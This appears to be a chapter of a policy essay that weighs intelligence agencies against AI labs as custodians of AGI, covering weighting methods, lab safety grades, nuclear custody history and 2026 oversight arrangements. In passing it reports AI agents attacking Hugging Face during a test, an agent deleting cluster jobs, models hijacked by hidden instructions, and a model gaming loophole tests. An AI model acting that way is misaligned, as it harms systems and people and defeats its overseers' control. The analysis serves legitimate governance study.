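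The strength of these common causes matters for the claim that each side has its own strengths. Suppose the agencies and the labs are equally likely to lead on any one quality. If the four leads are independent, the chance that one side leads on all four is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5 percent. If the leads are correlated at 0.5, and the differences between the sides follow a bell curve, the chance rises to 40 percent. At 0.9 it is about 74 percent. A split, with each side leading on at least one quality, is therefore likely if the qualities are independent and somewhat surprising if they are strongly correlated.

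Nobody has measured these correlations for custodians, and there are too few agencies and labs to measure them well. Research on countries is a rough comparison. The World Bank scores governments on six aspects of governance, including effectiveness, the rule of law and control of corruption. Langbein and Knack (2010), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None?*, found that the scores overlapped so much that they seemed to measure one broad thing. But these scores are based largely on the opinions of experts and business people, who may show a halo effect of their own.

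But some of the four qualities trade off against each other. An agency built to keep secrets will tend to be better at stopping spies and worse at informing its overseers, while a lab that hires freely will tend to argue more openly and leak more. These differences come from the institutions' purposes, so they are likely to outlast any particular director or chief executive. They are the best reason to expect agencies and labs each to keep some strengths of their own.

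The four qualities are therefore mostly separate in concept, though security competence and judgment overlap, and all four are probably correlated in practice. A change of leadership could reverse the smaller differences between the agencies and the labs within a year or two. The agencies' advantage in preventing theft would probably survive a bad director, because it rests on legal powers and guarded buildings. The labs' slight lead in volunteering bad news might disappear under a new chief executive, or in a year when a lab was running out of money.

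## Ranking two custodians on four qualities

The argument that neither the agencies nor the labs are the better custodian overall has three premises:

1. Security competence, restraint, candor and judgment are separate qualities.
2. Neither side is at least as good as the other on all four.
3. People have no agreed rule for how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another.

The comparison yields no single verdict. The four qualities are separate enough for the argument to begin, although security competence and judgment overlap. The claims about which custodian leads and about trade-offs still need to be examined.

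Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Two people buying a house together may disagree about how much a garden is worth compared with a short commute, and still both prefer a house with a much bigger garden that is only two minutes farther from work. People who weigh the four qualities differently could likewise all prefer the same custodian. Ruling out a verdict requires showing that reasonable people's weights differ enough to reverse the ranking of these two custodians.

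### Whether either side dominates

If one custodian dominates the other, we can rank them without weighting the four qualities. Everyone who cares about all four should prefer that custodian, whichever quality they care about most.

On the evidence so far, neither side leads on all four qualities. The agencies are better at preventing theft, and their overseers can check their claims more easily. The labs have a milder record of domestic misuse, more experience of containing AI systems, and a slight edge in volunteering bad news and changing course. Most of these leads are small, and a careful reader might doubt any one of them. Suppose she is 75 percent sure that the agencies lead on security competence, and 65, 55 and 60 percent sure that the labs lead on restraint, candor and judgment. If the four questions are independent, the agencies have about a 5 percent chance of leading on all four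 (0.75 × 0.35 × 0.45 × 0.40), and so do the labs (0.25 × 0.65 × 0.55 × 0.60). She should be about 90 percent sure that neither side leads on all four, though less sure if a side that leads on one quality is more likely to lead on the others.

The labs are closer to dominating than the agencies are. If a lab caught up on protection against theft, it would be level or ahead on most things, and the agencies' main remaining advantage would be that outsiders can inspect them. To dominate, the agencies would have to overtake the labs on restraint, candor and judgment.

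But the absence of dominance doesn't prove much, because neither side is likely to lead on every criterion if the list is long enough. If two sides are evenly matched and the qualities are independent, the chance that one side leads on every quality is one in eight with four qualities and one in 64 with seven. Anyone who dislikes a verdict can therefore avoid it by adding another quality to the list. The argument depends much more on whether people can agree about trade-offs.

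### Rankings with gaps

The economist Amartya Sen worked on a similar problem in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). Different measures of inequality sometimes rank the same two countries in opposite orders. Sen proposed calling one country more unequal than another only when all the reasonable measures rank them that way, and otherwise leaving the pair unranked. This gives a partial ordering, whereas a complete ordering puts every option above, below or level with every other.

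The same method works for weights. Instead of agreeing that security competence deserves exactly 40 percent of the total, people can agree on a range of acceptable weights and check whether the same custodian wins throughout it. The narrower the range, the more pairs they can rank. If they accept every possible weighting, they can rank one custodian above another only by dominance.

Sen later distinguished two kinds of gap in a ranking. A tentative gap would close with more information or thought. For example, nobody outside the intelligence services knows how well the NSA or Anthropic would withstand a full Chinese effort to steal an AGI, but in principle someone could find out. An assertive gap exists because the options have no ranking to discover. If a French citizen and a US senator accept the same facts about an agency but still disagree about it, the gap may be assertive.

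A legislature can still choose between two custodians it can't rank. Sen liked the old story of Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't decide which was better, even though either was better than starving. The legislature may choose for other reasons, such as cost or speed, but it can't claim that the four qualities determined its choice.

### A worked example

The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10. They are not estimates for any real agency or lab.

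| Quality | Agency | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Security competence | 7 | 4 |
| Restraint | 4 | 6 |
| Candor | 4 | 5 |
| Judgment | 5 | 6 |

Neither custodian scores higher on every quality. With equal weights, the lab wins narrowly, by 5.25 to 5.0. If security competence has weight *w* and the other three qualities share the rest equally, the agency scores 7*w* + 13(1 − *w*)/3 and the lab scores 4*w* + 17(1 − *w*)/3. These scores are equal when *w* is 4/13, or about 0.31, so raising security's weight from 25 percent to 31 percent is enough to put the agency ahead.

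If the other weights can differ too, the agency wins whenever security's weight is greater than (1 + *r*)/4, where *r* is the weight on restraint. The formula leaves out candor and judgment because the lab leads by one point on each, so moving weight between them doesn't affect the result. Someone who gives restraint no weight will prefer the agency if security's weight is more than 25 percent, and that threshold rises to 35 percent for someone who gives restraint 40 percent.

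Sen's method ranks the two custodians for some groups of people and not for others. Suppose every member of a committee gives security between 35 and 50 percent and restraint between 10 and 30 percent. The highest possible threshold for any member is 32.5 percent, so all of them prefer the agency, even though no two may have the same weights. Another committee's members give each of the two qualities between 20 and 40 percent. A member who gives security 40 percent and restraint 20 prefers the agency, and one with the opposite weights prefers the lab, so that committee has no ranking. If every possible set of weights were equally likely, about 34 percent of them would rank the agency first.

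Rules that don't use weights also disagree:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Count the qualities on which each leads | Lab, 3 to 1 |
| Compare their weakest qualities | Tie, 4 to 4 |
| Compare the weakest, then the next weakest | Lab, 5 to 4 |
| Consider only security competence | Agency, 7 to 4 |
| Require at least 5 on every quality | Both fail |

Ranking custodians by their weakest quality makes sense if any one failure could be a disaster. For example, strong security doesn't compensate for a custodian who plans a coup. Averaging the qualities makes more sense if strength in one can reduce the damage from weakness in another. Both conditions probably apply to AGI custody to some extent.

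The scale is also arbitrary, so a point of security competence may not be worth as much as a point of candor. If the agency scored 8 instead of 7 on security competence, equal weights would produce an exact tie. Real scores would be uncertain by much more than one point.

### How published comparisons reach a verdict

Three published works compare different kinds of AGI project on several criteria. None compares the NSA with Anthropic, but they show how people handle the trade-offs.

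In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider how merging the West's AGI projects into one would affect racing, concentration of power and the security of the models. A merger would end the race between the Western projects. They think this benefit is modest, because regulation could also slow that race and because competition sometimes makes companies safer, for example by giving them a reason to examine each other's systems. A merger could either ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead and allow a later pause. But it might also lead China to merge its own projects, or make a pause politically harder for a government that had justified the merger by the need to win. They are also unsure whether a merger would make theft less likely overall.

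They are more confident that merging would concentrate power. A single project would have no rival with the skill and motive to expose its wrongdoing, and it would have less reason to sell its best systems to others. It would also be closer to the White House, because the president would not have to divide attention among several projects. They therefore conclude that merging is "probably net bad," though they call the overall question very unclear.

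Davidson and Hadshar combine the effects informally, giving the most influence to the one whose direction they feel surest about. They acknowledge the risk in this, which is that an effect with an uncertain direction can still be large. Among the ways they could be wrong, they list the possibility that the dangers of an AI takeover or of spreading weapons technology outweigh the danger of concentrated power. They doubt this, partly because they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues do, but they have not modeled it. Much of the apparent disagreement about weights is therefore about probabilities.

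Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, uses ranks in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He compares a private project, a national one and a US-led project with allied governments and companies. He ranks them from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on seven properties, which fall into four patterns:

| Properties | Ranked 1 | Ranked 2 | Ranked 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and safety | Allied | National | Private |
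| Security | National | Allied | Private |
| Avoiding a harmful race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

Safety here means that the project would not deploy an AI until rigorous testing had shown it to be safe. The private project beats the national one on four properties and loses on three, so neither dominates. Adding up the ranks, which Belfield does not do, gives the private and national projects 16 each and the allied project a much better 10. The allied project does not dominate either, because it is less secure than a national project and Belfield considers it the hardest of the three to bring about.

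Ranks also don't show how far apart the options are. A national project might be slightly more secure than a private one or far more secure, and the table would look the same. Belfield gives no weights. He writes that the field has no consensus on who is most likely to achieve these goals, and that he wants to contribute to the debate without settling it. His list omits candor, unless legitimacy includes it. He wrote in 2024, before the labs' agents had attacked anyone. He ranked national projects ahead on safety because companies answer to markets and do not bear all the harm from an accident, not because any government had shown that it could control such a system.

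Bostrom compares his preferred model, open global investment, with each of its rivals. In one version, a single American company sells shares to people and governments around the world. Some shares carry one vote and others 1,000, and buyers from countries that accept a framework for responsible AI can get the 1,000-vote shares. Any one foreign country might own up to about 20 percent. He also describes a version with several companies and does not say which version he prefers.

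Bostrom's most precise comparison uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates that global stock ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. An American government project would score about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, because the rest of humanity would have none. Open investment is therefore slightly less unequal by this measure. However, the comparison equates a vote with a share. The richest 1 percent own almost half of the world's wealth, so they would have a large say in the company, whereas a poor American's vote counts as much as a rich one's.

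Bostrom's other criteria include fairness between countries, the risk of a coup, funding, and whether the people now in power would accept the plan. He thinks ordinary property law would protect a company better than new rules written for the occasion, and that a company and a government that could each block the other would be less dangerous than a project inside the security state. He admits that an international project run by governments might seem more legitimate. He concludes that open investment looks relatively attractive, but says comparing every plausible approach is beyond his paper's scope. He reaches this conclusion mainly by insisting on comparing realistic options, which favors companies because they already have the models.

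All three works consider theft, racing and concentrated power, but they reach different conclusions. Davidson and Hadshar lean toward keeping several projects, Belfield argues for the allied partnership, and Bostrom prefers companies with foreign shareholders. Different weights explain only part of the disagreement, because the works also score the same option differently. Belfield ranks his merged allied project as the least prone to misuse because several governments would share the decisions, while Davidson and Hadshar expect merging to make misuse easier. The field has no agreed scores and no agreed rule for combining them, and the lack of agreed scores may be the bigger problem.

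### Grades for the labs

The labs at least have a regular report card. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026. Each expert graded the areas they knew and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas equally. The five American companies did as follows:

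| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall score (maximum 4.3) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

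Existential safety means preparing for AI systems that match or surpass people. The Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek scored 0.88, 0.87 and 0.47. The French company Mistral came last with 0.33.

Changing the equal weights would hardly affect the order of the American companies. None of the five has a higher letter grade in any area than the company to its left in the table, so any set of weights applied to the letter grades gives the same order. The one exception comes from rounding. OpenAI scored slightly higher than Anthropic on risk assessment, so someone who cared about almost nothing else would put OpenAI first. The weights do matter between Meta and Z.ai, because Z.ai did better on current harms and worse almost everywhere else.

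Such a neat order is a little suspicious. The companies may really be consistently good or bad, because the same leaders and money affect all six areas. The experts' overall impression of each company may also have influenced all its grades, as happened with the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment.

These areas overlap only partly with the four qualities. Information sharing is close to candor, and governance includes protection for whistleblowers. Risk assessment and safety frameworks give some evidence of judgment. Restraint is covered only through indicators such as user privacy and military work. The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. The grades therefore leave out protection against theft, where the agencies have their clearest lead. The institute also had to assume that the companies'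 official reports were truthful, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey.

The panel criticized even Anthropic, the top scorer, for "questionable military engagements," including a reported link between its AI and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. According to the institute, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Restraint, as defined here, covers only the people a custodian is meant to serve, so it excludes the children in Minab. An Iranian would have good reason to reject that definition and would probably reject any ranking that used it.

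The security agencies seem to have no comparable public report card. A House committee has graded how 24 large federal agencies manage their computer systems since 2015, but it gives the whole Pentagon one grade and leaves out the CIA. Inspectors general rate agencies' information security every year on a five-step scale, but the results for intelligence agencies are mostly classified. There are detailed measurements of particular agency activities, such as the FBI's error rate in searching surveillance data. The auditors who produced that figure had access to the bureau's logs, and nobody on the institute's panel had such access at any lab. A table comparing agencies and labs would therefore mix close inspection of a few activities with a broad survey of public documents.

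### Putting security first

One way to rank the two custodians is to put security competence before the other three qualities. Aschenbrenner thinks protecting the weights from China is nearly reason enough for a government project. A stolen AGI would give a hostile government the same power and take away any lead that a careful custodian could use for safety work. If so, the custodian's candor before the theft matters little.

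Taken literally, this rule would rank an agency that is slightly better at stopping spies above one that is much better at everything else. Few people would accept that ranking if the first agency were a secret police force. Restraint would also still matter after a theft, because the original custodian would still have its copy and citizens would still live under its power.

The moderate version, that security deserves more weight than the other qualities, is harder to answer. In the worked example, a weight of 31 percent is enough for the agency to win. The best reply is that the invented score of 7 to 4 suits protection against theft, but security competence also includes containment, where the labs have a slight advantage. Suppose the agency scores 4 on containment and the lab scores 5, and that theft protection and containment count equally. The agency's score for security competence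 falls to 5.5 and the lab's rises to 4.5. With equal weights on the other qualities, the agency now wins only if security's weight is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. Someone can reasonably hold that view, but it is more than a slight preference for security. An agency can also guard model weights without holding them.

### Putting the danger of concentrated power first

Davidson and Hadshar, by contrast, worry more about a small group having the only AGI than about theft. A country may recover from a theft, but such a group could perhaps keep power permanently. They have not seen a plan that would stop a merged project from ignoring its checks once it was powerful enough. If they are right, restraint should carry more weight than security.

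Suppose, for illustration, that agency custody lowers the yearly chance of theft from 20 percent to 10 percent but raises the chance of a power grab from 1 percent to 2 percent. The agency is then the better choice unless a power grab would be more than ten times as bad as a theft. Someone who expects a power grab to lead to permanent dictatorship will think it is far more than ten times as bad. Someone who expects one to collapse within a few years, or who thinks a stolen AGI would lead to dictatorship abroad, may not. The weights depend on such beliefs, some of which evidence could change.

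Their argument is about the number of projects, so it counts against the agencies mainly because people who propose government custody usually propose a single project.

Having more projects also adds risk. A commenter on the essay by Davidson and Hadshar compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains safe and dangerous systems. If each draw has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, six independent draws have about a 26 percent chance of causing at least one. The commenter thinks a dangerous system does more harm than a safe one can prevent, so there should be as few draws as possible.

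Davidson replied that one good project could also make the others safer. A responsible lab might find a reliable way to make AI follow its developers' intentions and share it, or publish strong evidence that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power. The commenter thought the first would have a 75 percent chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe if it happened, and the second a 30 percent chance, but doubted that a company would give valuable secrets to its competitors. Davidson later said he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six. He saw danger in both racing and concentrated power, and his view doesn't settle the choice between agencies and labs.

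### When both sides fall short

Perhaps neither side is good enough, in which case it hardly matters which is better. No lab can yet protect its weights from a determined state, and the best grade for existential safety in the institute's index was a D+. No agency has publicly shown that it can control an advanced AI.

Using pass marks instead of weights still requires someone to decide how much of each quality is enough, and people who disagree about weights will disagree about that too. In the worked example, a single pass mark for every quality can't separate the two custodians, because each has a lowest score of 4. Marks that differ by quality can favor either one. Only the agency passes if the mark is 6 for security competence and 4 for the rest, while only the lab passes if it is 4 for security competence and 5 for the rest.

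The objection does show that a comparison can't prove that either custodian is acceptable. But rejecting both favors the labs by default, because they have the most capable models now and will keep them if a government does nothing else. Someone who thinks both fall short should therefore argue for a halt to development, or for changes that would bring one of them up to standard.

### Differences within each side

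Comparing "the labs" with "the agencies" may be a mistake, because the members of each group differ from one another. Anthropic's overall grade is about four times xAI's, and in 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau was right about Iraq's nuclear program when the CIA was wrong. If an agency had the invented scores of 7, 4, 4 and 5 and a lab scored 3 on everything, the claim that neither side leads on all four qualities would be false for that pair.

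Even one company's systems can vary a great deal, so its name is a poor guide to how any one of them will behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the safety startup Gray Swan. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to hijack with instructions hidden in the material it was reading, with attackers succeeding only 2.3 percent of the time. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 percent of the scenarios that tested whether a model would exploit loopholes to get a good score, compared with 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The two Google figures come from different tests, and all of these results describe models, which are not custodians.

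It makes sense to compare named institutions when making an actual choice. A president choosing between the Energy Department and Anthropic would learn little from averages across all agencies and all labs. The broad categories remain useful for differences that come from law. For example, even the best lab lacks the power to investigate foreign agents.

### Records that go out of date

A comparison that was accurate when made can also be wrong a few months later. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on these findings on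 July 7. OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face four days later, so the grades could not reflect it.

A company's ownership can also change. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when Bostrom wrote in June 2025, but late in 2026 Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic was selling shares to the public that day. Bostrom points out that listed companies have to disclose more and accept more scrutiny, which should help with candor. They also have to deal with activist investors, who may oppose a pause that costs billions in revenue, and this could weaken restraint.

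These changes are a reason to repeat the comparison. The institute regrades the companies about twice a year, and a government could do the same for its own agencies with better access. Some features, such as the agencies' legal powers and outsiders' weak access to the labs, also change slowly enough to plan around. Anyone who chose a custodian based on last year's good behavior would need some way to take the system back.

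## Dividing custody among institutions

A custodian can do without one of the four qualities if another institution supplies it and the custodian can't shut that institution out. Banks, for example, hire guards, open their books to examiners and keep vaults that take two people to open. Similarly, one institution could hold an AGI's weights while others protected the system, inspected it or had to approve certain uses.

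### What outsiders can supply

Protection against theft is the easiest quality for one institution to provide to another, because national security agencies can use their powers and information on someone else's behalf. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a June memo in which Trump told the agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries.

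Agencies that help protect AGI need enough staff. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps civilian agencies and private companies defend their networks, had lost about 1,000 people, a third of its workforce. It then furloughed staff during a 75-day shutdown of its parent department. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that by May the agency planned to hire a little over 300 people. An agency may also want to use the system it protects, as the NSA already does with Mythos. Agencies would find it harder to help contain AGI than to help guard it, since nobody has yet shown that they can contain it reliably.

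The law can compel a custodian to be more candid. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest using the Defense Production Act to survey the labs every quarter about their most capable models, including those they use only internally. The government could keep the answers confidential, so the survey would inform officials but not necessarily Congress or the public. A subpoena also cannot recover records that were never kept. Anthropic, for example, kept no log of the agent that deleted jobs on its cluster.

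Outsiders can improve a custodian's judgment by giving a second opinion, but the custodian can ignore it, as the CIA did when the Energy Department's specialists disagreed about Iraq's aluminum tubes. A second opinion is worth more if the outsiders can at least delay a decision. Outsiders can also remove an incentive to decide badly, such as the pressure to release a model before a competitor does. Under the Defense Production Act, the president could let the labs agree not to release models with certain abilities, and the companies would have a defense against antitrust suits.

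Restraint is the hardest of these qualities to ensure, because an institution that wants to misuse its system also wants to evade whoever is checking it. The usual remedy is to require a second party's consent, such as the warrant police need from a judge.

Cryptography offers a way to enforce such a rule. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret number *s*, such as the key to an encrypted file, among three parties so that any two can recover it and one alone learns nothing. Pick a random number *a* and define *f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax*. Give the parties *f*(1), *f*(2) and *f*(3). Two points determine a straight line, so any two parties can work out where it crosses zero, which is *s*. One point fits a line through every possible secret. (In practice, the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, so that the size of a share gives nothing away.)

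Suppose a lab, an agency and a court each hold a share of the key to an AGI's weights. For illustration, each has a 10 percent chance of approving an abusive use and a 10 percent chance of refusing a legitimate one, and they decide independently.

| Who must agree | Abusive use goes ahead | Legitimate use blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
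| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring approval from two of three institutions prevents more abuse and blocks less legitimate work than relying on a single custodian. Requiring approval from all three prevents almost every abuse but often blocks legitimate work. If the three always decide alike, the rates of abuse and of blocked legitimate work are both 10 percent under either rule, the same as with a single custodian.

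The mathematics protects only the key. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so whoever controls the computer could copy them or use the model for other purposes unless the hardware prevented it. Three institutions also couldn't approve millions of requests a day, but they could realistically approve new kinds of use, such as analyzing citizens' messages, and changes to the model's limits.

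### Civilian custody of the atomic bomb

The United States has divided custody of a dangerous technology before. The Army built the first atomic bombs and expected to keep control of them. Many of the project's scientists lobbied against military control, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the program to the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilians. From January 1947 the commission owned the nuclear material, the laboratories and the bombs. The armed forces could get a weapon only if the president ordered the commission to deliver it.

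The military disliked depending on civilians for its most powerful weapon. In July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked for custody of the atomic bombs. Truman refused, and Forrestal recorded in his diary that the president did not want a lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop one. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman transferred nine bombs to the Air Force. Eisenhower transferred many more as he spread weapons to bases around the world, and by the time he left office the military held most of the stockpile. In 1967 Lyndon Johnson ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to hand over the remaining finished weapons.

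All of this was legal, because the act set no limit on the transfers the president could order. Each step also had a reasonable military justification, since bombers on alert could not wait for civilians to arrive with the bombs. An AGI custodian would face similar pressure to be ready, and a president could probably end a division of custody the same way if the law allowed it.

Design and production stayed under civilian control. Private contractors ran the government-owned laboratories. The University of California managed Los Alamos and Livermore, and an AT&T subsidiary ran Sandia without profit for more than forty years. This arrangement resembles Aschenbrenner's joint venture more closely than Boeing does, because the government owned what the contractors made.

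Dividing responsibility for nuclear weapons among institutions had benefits. The military held the weapons, but in late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases and noticed a danger: American bombs were on allied aircraft, in some cases guarded by a single American sentry. Sandia, a civilian laboratory, had been developing a remedy, coded locks, which President Kennedy ordered for nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962.

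Locks on weapons work only if the custodians use them properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Air Force kept the unlock code on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros for years. The Air Force denied it.

The laboratories also gave each other second opinions. Congress and the commission supported Livermore partly as a rival to Los Alamos, and scientists at each reviewed the other's designs. Since the 1990s the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have reported every year on whether the stockpile is safe and reliable, and by law their letters must reach the president unaltered. No nuclear weapon has ever gone off without authorization. Divided custody, better engineering and luck may all have contributed to this record.

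The commission had a worse record on candor. It ran the bomb tests in Nevada while being responsible for public safety, and it repeatedly assured people living downwind that the fallout was harmless. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave regulation of civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons plants, which later passed to the Energy Department, continued to oversee their own safety until Congress created an independent safety board for them in 1988.

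### Security at its worst

The arrangement's best-known failure was in security. In the late 1990s investigators suspected that China had obtained secrets about American warheads, possibly from Los Alamos. President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate, and its panel, led by former senator Warren Rudman, published *Science at its Best, Security at its Worst* in June 1999.

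The panel admired the laboratories' scientific work but thought their security had been poor for two decades, despite repeated warnings. It blamed a culture of arrogance, managers who neglected security, and an organization so confusing that it was hard to hold anyone responsible. In one case, officials took years to fix a broken doorknob that left sensitive nuclear information exposed. The panel called the Energy Department a dysfunctional bureaucracy that could not reform itself. It also thought that some people in Washington had exaggerated how much China had gained.

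The government's response also caused harm. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear data. He spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count. The judge apologized to him for his treatment. Prosecutors never showed that he had given secrets to China.

The panel recommended a new agency, either independent or largely self-governing within the Energy Department. Congress chose the second option and created the National Nuclear Security Administration. In 2014 another expert panel told Congress that the experiment had failed, partly because the department's offices still interfered with the agency's work.

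The military has also made serious mistakes with nuclear weapons, though the report is often taken as evidence against civilian custody. In August 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody guarded them properly for about 36 hours. The laboratories' history shows that access to security expertise is not enough. The Energy Department could draw on all the government's expertise, but contractors and officials could put off fixing the problems inspectors found. A lab with an AGI could also put off fixes unless its guards had the power to shut down an unsafe system.

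### Seven features for a government project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) supposes that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development and works out which checks the project would need. She takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea.

| Feature | Main contents | Quality it mainly supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports, urgent warnings and a protected channel for dissent | Candor |
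| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt training | Judgment |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts can block training or internal use | Judgment |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors check the safety work, and a separate team estimates the risk | Candor and judgment |
| Intelligence and scenario planning | An office apart from the developers tracks rivals and prepares for crises | Judgment |
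| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a treaty | Judgment, by making a joint pause possible |
| Automated research plan | Limits on the authority of AI researchers and on how far they speed up the work | Containment |

Several events trigger a report, including each large increase in effective computing power and the appearance of any ability on a set list. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse would adapt CRITIC, the government's network for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

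Any employee who suspected imminent danger could stop a training run through a single designated contact. The contact would have no dealings with the model, so the model could not talk them out of stopping the run. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, which would limit the damage a saboteur could do by stopping the project on false grounds. Before training resumed, the technical teams would have to give the board a safety case.

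The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would have more power than most of its nuclear precedents. The Energy Department must respond to the independent safety board's recommendations but can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give her board binding authority, with a two-thirds or similar majority required for decisions that would be hard to reverse. She would recruit its members from bodies such as METR and the government's own AI testers, because ordinary machine learning researchers often know little about catastrophic risks.

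These features would help a government project with two of the agencies' weaknesses. A separate risk team and an intelligence office with no stake in building the system would make it harder to exaggerate China's progress to justify haste. But nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a system much smarter than its makers. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that a project following her rules would probably have to pause. A pause would make the project much less attractive to a government that wanted to win a race.

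Her design barely addresses restraint. She leaves the danger of concentrated power outside her scope, apart from telling the project to plan for a coup by insiders. The board could rule only on whether a model was technically safe, and the government would still decide on its strategic use. The board would therefore have no power to stop officials from using a technically safe model to spy on citizens.

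### The arrangements of 2026

The labs still hold the weights, and most of the new arrangements give the government or private evaluators a way to examine the models. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 after abruptly postponing a nearly identical one in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the NSA's director decide, after classified tests, which models are dangerous enough at hacking to count as "covered." Its voluntary 30-day window applies only to these models and comes before their developers release them to other trusted partners.

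The order allows 30 days for review before release, compared with 90 in the earlier draft and the 14 that some in the industry wanted, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Through the order, people with classified knowledge give the labs a second opinion on hacking, but the labs get much less help with other dangers. A review tied to release can also come too late, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test inside the company.

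OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress require labs to submit the most capable models for evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, before public release. Labs would also have to protect unreleased weights, report serious incidents involving deployed models and hire an outside auditor every year. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the lab could release the model without penalty. Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

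Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that an evaluator that can't refuse permission is not really a gate. If the government were too busy, the model would ship anyway, so she suggests a limited extension instead. She also warns that Congress could cancel the state laws years before CAISI had the methods to replace them. OpenAI says that CAISI should take on new duties only when it has the capacity, but it doesn't apply that condition as clearly to overriding the states. According to Khan, Anthropic published a rival framework eight days later that would let the government block or reverse a release that failed testing. Anthropic's version would add more outside judgment, but it would also give officials a power they could abuse.

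In September Amodei voluntarily committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's November pilot with METR and other groups is a first step toward that. On September 29 six companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but no court could enforce it. State law is binding, but California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire any.

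On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, is also a member. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that in mid-October the force told the labs to report incidents and began work on a 120-day deadline. That deadline falls in February 2027.

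The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. According to National Law Review, the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It has asked prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges.

| Arrangement | Security | Restraint | Candor | Judgment |
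|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Help finding and fixing software flaws | None | Voluntary early access | Tests of hacking ability |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Rules for protecting unreleased weights | None | Audits and incident reports | Evaluation that can't block release |
| Evaluators inside labs | Little | Little | Access on the lab's terms | Advice |
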